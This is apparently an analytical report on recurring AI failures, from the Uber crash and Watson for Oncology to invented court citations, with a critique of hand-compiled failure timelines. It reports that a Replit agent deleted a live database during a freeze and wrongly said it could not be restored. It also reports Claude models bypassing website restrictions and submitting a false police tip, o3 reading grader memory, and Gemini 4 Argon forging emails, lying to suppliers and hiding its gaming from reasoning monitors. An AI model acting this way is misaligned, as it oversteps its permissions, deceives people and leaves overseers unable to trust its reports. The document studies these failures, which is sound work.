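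Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began suppressing braking without alerting the operator. When the second ended, the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the software was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound a warning. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

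The car could have stopped in time if the software had made a correct prediction earlier. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its deceleration by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The car was still about 50 metres away when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact.

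The operator, who was the human safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. In late 2017 Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

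Uber rewrote the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake immediately even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company also left Volvo's braking system on and returned to two-person crews. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

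### Cancer advice and house prices

Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s, only advised doctors on treatment. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. IBM developed it with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from the year before, which described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and attributed them to the program's training. The program had learned from a small number of invented cases, with treatments chosen by a few specialists for each type of cancer, rather than from the records and outcomes of large numbers of real patients. At best it could reproduce those specialists' preferences. In one example, it suggested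 a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding badly. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that this was a test and that the patient was hypothetical.

Hospitals mostly judged Watson by how often it agreed with their own doctors. In a study at an Indian hospital group, Watson agreed with the doctors in 93% of breast cancer cases. STAT reported that a Danish hospital found agreement of only about 33% and dropped the program. Neither figure measures whether the advice was right. A program can agree with doctors who are wrong, and a New York specialist's preferred treatment may be unsuitable or unavailable in Denmark.

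No public inquiry examined the recommendations. University of Texas auditors reviewed the contracts and payments for a separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center. The center had spent $62 million on a system it never used to treat patients, and the auditors gave no opinion on whether the technology worked. IBM later withdrew Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health data business. The known evidence supports calling Watson a failure as a product, but it does not establish that the program's advice injured anyone.

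Through a service called Zillow Offers, the American property website Zillow bought houses directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them within months. It based each offer on a prediction of what the house would sell for after repairs, and from early 2021 it used its automated estimate as the opening offer on some houses.

House prices rose very quickly in the first half of 2021 and then more slowly. Zillow's forecasts were too low at first, then became too high just as the company was buying at its fastest rate. It bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Because of a shortage of repair workers, Zillow held houses longer, which gave prices more time to diverge from the forecasts.

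Anyone who buys this way also faces a selection problem. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and the buyer offers the forecast prices of $285,000 and $315,000. The average error is zero, but if the first owner refuses and the second accepts, the buyer has overpaid by $15,000. Sellers often know things about their houses that a forecast misses, so the accepted offers tend to be the ones that are too high. A company can therefore lose money on the houses it buys even if its forecasting program does well in a test on all houses.

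In November 2021 Zillow closed its home-buying service, cut about a quarter of its staff and wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million. The business lost $881 million before tax that year. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Shareholders sued, alleging that managers had raised offers above the algorithm's figures to buy more houses and concealed this from investors. If the allegations are true, the algorithm's forecasts were only part of the cause.

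### Air Canada's chatbot

The Air Canada case involved a much smaller loss, but a tribunal decided who was responsible for it. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used a chatbot on the airline's website to ask about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating this policy.

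In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

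The ruling held Air Canada responsible but did not establish how the chatbot came to give the wrong answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place more than two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Commentators often present the case as a language model inventing a policy, but an employee may have written the wrong answer into a script. If so, the program repeated its instructions correctly and the error was human, as with the penalties at St George's. In February 2023, the airline had told Moffatt that it had noted the misleading wording so that it could update the chatbot.

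### Lawsuits over suicides

Soon afterwards, families filed far more serious lawsuits over what chatbots had said, after people killed themselves following long conversations with a chatbot. Most of what the public knows about these conversations comes from the families' complaints, which are allegations rather than findings.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, in October 2024, eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the product's design had made him emotionally dependent on it and that the company had failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the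 product had caused the death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16 and had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. They alleged that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages but no one ended the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In November 2025 other plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.

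On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in a statement that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. A chatbot might correctly suggest a helpline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. This makes the alleged failure plausible, but it does not show whether Adam Raine would have lived without ChatGPT.

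The companies changed their products before any trial. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations that November. California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### The Replit database

In each of these conversations, the chatbot's words could do harm only if a person acted on them. An AI agent can act on its own, because its makers connect a language model to tools that run commands. One such agent, made by the company Replit to write and run software from plain-language requests, caused harm this way in July 2025.

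Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing was to change without his approval. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then responded that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

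The agent also wrote that it had panicked when queries returned no results. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to account for a mistake generates a plausible account and may not have access to the process that caused it. Replit's setup is a more useful explanation. The agent could change the live database while it was still developing the application, and the freeze did not technically block such changes. According to SaaStr, the agent also lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which would help explain its wrong answer about recovery.

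Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days he announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve recovery and add a mode in which users could plan without letting the agent change anything. According to Replit's later documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy for most applications. This protects the data better than an instruction does, because it works even when the model fails to follow the instruction.

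No independent body investigated the incident, so the account comes from Lemkin's posts, Masad's replies and the agent's own output. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written database entry, refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin recovered the data. Anyone using such entries to measure severity would overstate this incident's severity.

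### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside organisations' websites during tests and internal use. Federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the sites. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports four types of behaviour, including exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on data.

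Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Examples in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* include a test in which a university's online analysis tool returned an error and the model used a flaw in the university's server to finish the calculation. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The server case resembles older cases of programs reaching a goal in a way their designers did not intend. The form case is closer to an ordinary misreading of a web page, although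 it resulted in a real form being sent.

In the Philadelphia case, on 18 July 2026, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site that collects information on unsolved murders. The model submitted a form there claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page described no suspect. This happened because its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. From the transcript, Anthropic judged that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change that view.

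The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip and probably would not have found it without Anthropic's disclosure.

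Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less serious than security incidents it had disclosed earlier. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed the incidents it disclosed in July to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left a test environment connected to the internet. Outsiders can check little of the October report because Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations, some at their request. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police found the submission in the site's records and issued their own statement.

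Anthropic ended the test that had produced the tip, cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began changing how it trains its models to make such behaviour less likely. Ghaffary writes that, on the day of the report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by incidents involving their models. If companies comply, a larger share of cases like the Philadelphia tip will be reported.

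## The same kinds of failure in later years

Claude used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Programs had been exploiting flaws to reach their goals since the early 1980s. Whether the case counts as a repeat depends on whether failures are compared by outcome, cause or setting. Two failures can have the same outcome, such as a death, but quite different causes. They can also share a cause but occur in settings as different as a war game and a web server.

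### A car crash and a can of bear spray

In 2019 Scott and Yampolskiy proposed a scheme for classifying AI failures. They tag each failure with codes on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Number of codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 9 | Physical harm to individuals, financial harm to a company |
| Agency | 4 | Accidental, negligent, intentional, malicious |
| Preventability | 4 | Trivially preventable, unpreventable |
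| Stage of the product's life | 6 | Design, testing, operation |

How often the failures in a list seem to recur depends on how finely they are classified. Sorting by agency alone gives four classes, so at least two of any five failures must share a class. Using one code from each dimension gives 9 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 864 classes. Scott and Yampolskiy often give a failure several consequences and several stages, and allowing every combination of those gives 511 × 4 × 4 × 63 = 515,088 classes. With that many classes, a few dozen failures would hardly ever share one.

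The full codes also produce odd matches. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe has the same four codes as an incident in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray: physical harm, negligence, "preventable with some difficulty" and the testing stage. A fatal Tesla crash shares only the physical harm code with the Uber crash. A search for the Uber crash's full code would therefore return the warehouse incident but not the Tesla crash. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that judgements of agency and preventability are subjective.

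Comparing failures by cause is more useful, because a remedy has to act on the cause. But groups based on cause do not always match the everyday names for failures. Programs that game their objectives have the same cause in very different settings, while abusive chatbots have the same outcome but only partly the same cause. Wrongful arrests after face-recognition searches are alike in cause, outcome and setting, as are invented citations in court filings, so both kinds of failure are easier to count.

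### Objective gaming

A designer has to choose how to measure a program's success, and the measure rarely captures everything the designer wants. Objective gaming occurs when the program scores well on the measure in a way the designer did not intend.

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford, searched for useful rules of thumb and gave each one a value based on what it had helped discover. One early rule, H59, quickly reached nearly the maximum value. Lenat found that it discovered nothing, but added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced something valuable. Eurisko's rules could change the program's code, including any safeguard in it, so Lenat moved a small part of the code out of their reach.

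Lenat also used Eurisko to design fleets that won a space-war game tournament in 1981 and 1982. In the second year the rules took account of a fleet's agility, so Eurisko had its fleet destroy its own damaged ships to keep them from slowing the rest. Exploiting a rule counts as a failure only when the designer wanted something else, and here the tactic was legal and Lenat wanted to win.

In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures over many generations, keeping those with the highest average speed over the ground. Scott and Yampolskiy recount that some grew tall and rigid and got their speed from falling over, which was not what Sims wanted. He prevented this by letting each creature collapse and settle before he began measuring. Other creatures, bred for swimming, twitched rapidly to draw energy from an error in the simulated physics. In 1997 a program for playing five-in-a-row on an unlimited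 board won by making moves so far away that its opponents' programs crashed.

By 2016 programs were finding such tricks through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them again and again, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

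Language models now do this in software work. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program but instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the grading code had already worked out. On another set of tasks, METR found gaming in under 1% of runs. The model could see the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference.

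The latest cases date from October 2026. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the company's new model tried in rare cases during training to game its grading. Andon Labs, a start-up, found more cases in a test that gives models a simulated vending-machine business and ranks them by final bank balance. According to *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Argon came third after forging confirmation emails, lying to suppliers and refusing refunds for faulty goods. In its written reasoning, it rejected one refund because paying would lower its score.

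These cases show recurrence over more than forty years, but they provide little evidence about growth. Failure rates for Sims's creatures and o3's runs can't be compared because they have no common denominator, and METR's two figures for the same model differ by a factor of more than 40. The 2016 timeline omits repeats, so it would list no further failures of this kind after Eurisko.

### Tay and Grok

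Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it after about 16 hours. Tay learned from its conversations and would repeat a phrase on request. Users organised to feed it racist and sexist material, and it posted praise of Hitler. Microsoft apologised and said a "coordinated attack" had exploited a weakness that its testing had missed.

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the same network, now called X, also praised Hitler. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI traced this to a change in the instructions that accompanied every request. The new instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to match extremist posts. xAI said the change had been live for 16 hours and the underlying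 language model was not at fault. The company is the only source for most of this explanation, but it had published some of Grok's instructions, and outsiders could see xAI delete a line about politically incorrect claims.

Both chatbots used strangers' posts as material for public replies, with too few safeguards against harmful output. Tay's users had to work to corrupt it, while xAI had instructed Grok to imitate whatever it found. Better defences against organised abuse might therefore have prevented Tay's failure, but would have done less to prevent Grok's.

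It is unsettled whether the agency in such cases should be coded as accidental or malicious. Scott and Yampolskiy tagged Tay as accidental. Two years later, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found malicious intent in eight. In three of the eight, people manipulated AI into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech, which also describes Tay's case.

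The remedies were narrow. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, was meant to avoid politics and religion, but in 2017 it told a reporter that the Qur'an was very violent. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI began publishing the chatbot's instructions. The Hitler posts followed within two months. Around the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of real people at users' request until xAI restricted the feature. Classified by mechanism, this was a new kind of failure because Grok was doing what users asked, though a coarser scheme would group it with the earlier abusive chatbots.

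### Arrests after false face matches

In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams outside his home near Detroit, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours. A face-recognition search had linked a blurred security-camera image to his old driving-licence photo. When the *New York Times* reported the case that June, it was the first known wrongful arrest in the United States based on a false face match. Police had already arrested Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Michael Oliver in Detroit on false matches in 2019, but their cases became public only later. Scott and Yampolskiy list an even earlier arrest, of a man misidentified as a thief in Apple's shops, although Apple denied using face recognition there.

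Face recognition software compares one image with every photo in a collection and returns the most similar faces. If the collection holds 10 million photos and a stranger's photo has a one-in-a-million chance of passing as a match, a search produces about ten false matches, whether or not the culprit is in the collection. With 100 million photos, it produces about a hundred. Police can narrow the list with other evidence, but in several cases they went straight to a witness with a set of photos that included the software's match. This is a weak check because the software returned that person's photo for its resemblance to the culprit, so a witness is likely to make the same mistake.

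The three men arrested in the earliest cases were all Black. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that many face-recognition programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Better training data can narrow that gap, but a search of a huge collection can still return a lookalike.

Detroit police already had a policy that a face-recognition match was only a lead, but in February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. In 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face-recognition result, or on a photo line-up held directly after one. The settlement binds only Detroit. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. That July, federal marshals arrested Angela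 Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail, although her bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Her case received national attention in March 2026.

The *Washington Post* had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States by January 2025, so the total is at least ten. One or two known cases a year are too few to show a growth curve, and cases often become public through lawsuits long after the arrest. The failure rate is unknown because nobody publishes a national count of searches.

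### Invented citations in court filings

The growth of a single kind of failure is easiest to see in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that, when challenged, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

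An American case citation has a regular form: two names, a volume number, an abbreviated series title and a page number. A language model trained on many citations can produce a new one in the correct form without looking anything up, and a reader can't tell from the text alone that it was made up.

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called that hope naive, because Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had by then collected 116 cases. Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. A false citation therefore leads to an entry only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it.

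Charlotin's page shows only the current total, so earlier totals have to come from people who recorded them at the time. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Jones, 2025), sent to a mailing list, gives the total for July 2025. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) gives the December total, and *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives the one for October 2026. The table uses December 15 for "mid-December".

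| Date | Total cases | Added per day since the previous row | Doubling time at that growth rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | | | Willison |
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | 1.8 | 60 days | Jones |
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 | 3.3 | 86 days | Social Science Space |
| 25 April 2026 | 1,352 | 4.8 | 144 days | Charlotin |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.7 | 208 days | Charlotin |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | 4.8 | 259 days | Demir |

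The doubling time more than quadrupled in 17 months, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed the same. Additions sped up during 2025, when Social Science Space wrote of an "explosion", and then held at just under five a day for ten months. Since mid-December 2025 the total has grown almost exactly linearly.

The straight line may partly reflect how fast the maintainers can add cases. freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing* reports that they cannot keep up with new ones. If they can process only about five a day, the total will rise at that rate however many decisions judges write. Adding older cases late also affects the count. Demir notes that 1,264 of the 2,203 cases are from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years, but the database held only 719 in mid-December 2025. The extra 220 are older cases, apart from any decided in the last two weeks of that month.

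Counting by the date of the decision avoids part of this problem. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted the American cases involving lawyers. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 465. The yearly growth factor would then be 3.5, 15 and 2.2, although late additions will probably raise the last figure. For all American cases, including people who represent themselves, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives 526 in 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026, which is also about double the 2025 pace. A jump followed by slower growth does not fit a single exponential curve, but the number of cases is still rising fast.

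A separate British list, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, is also growing. It had 76 suspected and confirmed cases on 3 September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and had reached 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

#### More use, worse models or more checking

The recorded count could have risen because people used AI more, because AI made errors at a higher rate, or because courts caught a larger share of the errors. The error rate is the best measured of these. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57%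 for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

These rates can't explain the early growth in cases, because models made up citations far more often in 2023, when courts recorded a handful of cases, than in 2025, when they recorded hundreds. The later rise in the error rate could have contributed, but even if every lawyer had switched from the best model to GPT-5.1, errors would have increased only about fivefold. American cases involving lawyers grew 15-fold between 2024 and 2025, which leaves a factor of about three for other causes. Longer lists of citations explain part of that, since Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document.

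Use of AI has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That is an increase of only a fifth, but it doesn't show how much each trainee uses AI. The survey may also cover the wrong people. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. People without a lawyer accounted for another 160 cases. Nobody has a year-by-year count of how many filings from these groups were written with AI.

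Checking has probably increased as well. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and Hicks describes free software that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million. But in 933 of the cases Demir counted, a party cited a real authority for something it did not support, and finding that kind of error requires reading the decision. How much of the growth comes from closer checking is unknown, and measuring it would require checking random samples of filings from several years in the same way.

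Scientific papers provide something close to that test. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) applied one automatic check to the references in several large collections of papers. It estimated that by August 2025 the share of references invented by AI had risen to 1.91% on SSRN, a site for preprints mainly in the social sciences, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Closer checking cannot explain that rise, because the method stayed the same. Fields where authors appeared to use language models more also had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. This supports wider use as a cause, although the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between fields. The pattern is probably similar in lawyers' filings.

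Courts have tried fines, suspensions and new rules. According to Vaquill, the median dollar figure in American cases involving lawyers is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. California now requires its courts to have policies on generative AI, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations. The latest cases also involve judges. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal order in Mississippi that a law clerk drafted with AI. The order cited a nonexistent decision and quoted invented legislation. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

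### Why the failures return

The oldest explanation for these recurring failures is that their cause remains. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that a learning program prevented from exploiting its reward will always obtain a lower reward. Sims could block one trick by changing how he measured speed, but the next trick still earned a higher reward than swimming as intended. No general remedy has removed that incentive, which is why objective gaming has persisted from evolved creatures to language models.

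Invented citations may partly have the same cause. Demir draws on a 2025 analysis by Adam Kalai and colleagues, who argue that language models make things up because training and testing reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth zero. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. To see how models behave when they should decline, Demir used 5,314 questions that each offered several statements of what a cited case had decided, along with the option "none". In 1,670 of the questions, none of the statements was correct, but six language models still chose one in 38 to 86% of those questions. Most were cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

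*Why do models task game* found a more direct link. Models that cheated more often on tasks also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a nonexistent software tool. Its explanation is tentative, because the correlation might reflect some developers putting less effort into preventing both behaviors.

New people also repeat old mistakes. Incident databases exist largely to prevent this, and the court cases show how hard it is. Only five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, accounting for 12 of the 114 cases. Nearly all the rest were caught for the first time. A lawyer may well learn from being sanctioned, but the sanction does little to prevent the same mistake by other lawyers, who may never have heard of *Mata*. The wrongful arrests have similarly spread from Detroit to police forces that its settlement does not cover.

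Some remedies remove only the visible sign of a failure. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Argon, which describes a small training run in which pressure against gaming affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with gaming became 61% less common, while signs of gaming in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of gaming that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Lawyers in an Oregon case did something similar, according to Vaquill. They deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the legal claims that the cases were supposed to support, and in December 2025 the judge called it a cover-up.

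Williams and Yampolskiy favour a broader theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems with tightly linked parts will produce accidents that their operators cannot understand. The theory explains the flash crash better than it explains a false citation, which involves only one person, one chatbot and a missing check that anyone could have done. A related idea in their paper, that a good safety record makes people complacent, fits the court cases well. At GPT-4o's best rate of 1.23%, a lawyer who checks 50 citations has a 54% chance of finding all of them real. That lawyer might reasonably decide to stop checking, but a brief with ten citations would still have about a 12% chance of containing a false one.

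## Timelines of failures compiled by hand

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's 2016 claim of an "exponential trend" rests on a list of sixteen dated entries. They give no growth rate or fitted curve with the list, so the way to test the claim is to count the entries.

| Year | New entries | Running total | Steady exponential curve from 1 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1982 | 1 | 2 | 3.1 |
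| 1983 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2009 | 0 | 3 | 11.4 |
| 2010 | 1 | 4 | 12.0 |
| 2011 | 1 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2013 | 1 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 2015 | 4 | 10 | 15.2 |
| 2016 | 6 | 16 | 16.0 |

The last column shows the only exponential curve that starts and ends at the same totals as the list. The total doubles four times, from 1 to 16, in the 57 years between the first and last entries, so the curve doubles about every 14 years. It reaches 11 by the end of 2009, when the list had 3 entries.

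The number of failures on the list rose from one to three between 1959 and 1983, a doubling time of about 15 years. It then stayed at three for 26 years. From 2010 to 2016 it rose from four to 16, doubling every three years. Neither doubling time fits the whole list. Counting back from 2016 at the three-year rate gives a total of one in 2004, but the list already had three entries by 1983.

Even the years from 2010 to 2016 are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate. The list gained 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 4 and 6 entries in those years, so ten of its sixteen entries come from the last two. A single jump in 2015 would explain these numbers about as well as steady doubling. The running total hides this uneven pattern because it can never fall, and years without entries, such as 2012 and 2014, appear only as flat steps. However, the six entries for 2016 may understate that year's total, because the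 latest event on the list dates from July.

### Two more years of searching

The version that Yampolskiy published in the journal *Foresight*, online in November 2018, has more than ten entries from before 2010, compared with three in the first version. The added early failures, including TALE-SPIN and the St George's program, had all happened before the first list came out.

These additions remove most of the 26-year pause and slow the later rise. The total grew from one entry in 1958 to more than ten by 2009, doubling about every 14 or 15 years. Scott and Yampolskiy put the whole list at "several dozen" failures. If that means 40 to 60, the total has doubled roughly every four to five years since 2009, compared with slightly under three years on the first list between 2009 and 2016. Growth still speeds up after 2009, but by much less than on the first list.

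The popular version in Mind Matters, from 2020, has twenty entries. Only four are from before 2010, and the list stops in 2016, so the long pause reappears. Within about four years, the number of early failures listed went from three to more than ten, then down to four, depending on how hard the compiler had searched and how much space he had, but the sentence about the exponential trend hardly changed.

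### What the first-occurrence rule counts

Even with a better search, the list would not measure how often AI fails, because it omits repeats. For example, all 2,203 court cases in Damien Charlotin's database would be a single entry, dated 2023.

The rule can hide growth almost completely. Suppose AI systems can fail in K different ways, all equally likely. After n failures, the expected number of different kinds seen so far is

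K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ)

If there are 100 possible kinds of failure, 100 failures will include about 63 kinds, 200 about 87 and 400 about 98. The number of failures doubles each time, but a list of the kinds seen so far grows by 24 entries, then by 11, and soon stops growing.

K is not fixed, because new products bring new ways to fail. Nobody could list an abusive Twitter chatbot, or a patrol robot that ran into a child, before such products existed. Under the 2016 paper's general law, each new task for AI should eventually add an entry to the list. The list therefore tracks, if anything, the range of jobs people give to AI, which widened quickly after 2010.

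The compiler also has to apply the rule consistently. The Mind Matters version adds a game-playing program that exploited its reward in 2016, although the same list includes Eurisko under 1982 for cheating. It also adds a beauty contest in which an AI marked down dark-skinned entrants, although two existing entries already cover racial bias. These additions count as new kinds of failure only if the kinds are defined narrowly, and narrower definitions will give the best-reported years more entries.

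### Four entries checked against the list's own rules

Each entry is supposed to be the first of its kind, to be a failure of the intelligence the system was designed to show, and to have no deliberate cause. Four of the sixteen entries are doubtful on at least one of these criteria.

The 2010 entry is "Complex AI stock trading software caused a trillion dollar flash crash." Its footnote links to an unrelated article about software for predicting crime. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual fund company set out that afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in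 the previous minute, whatever the price.

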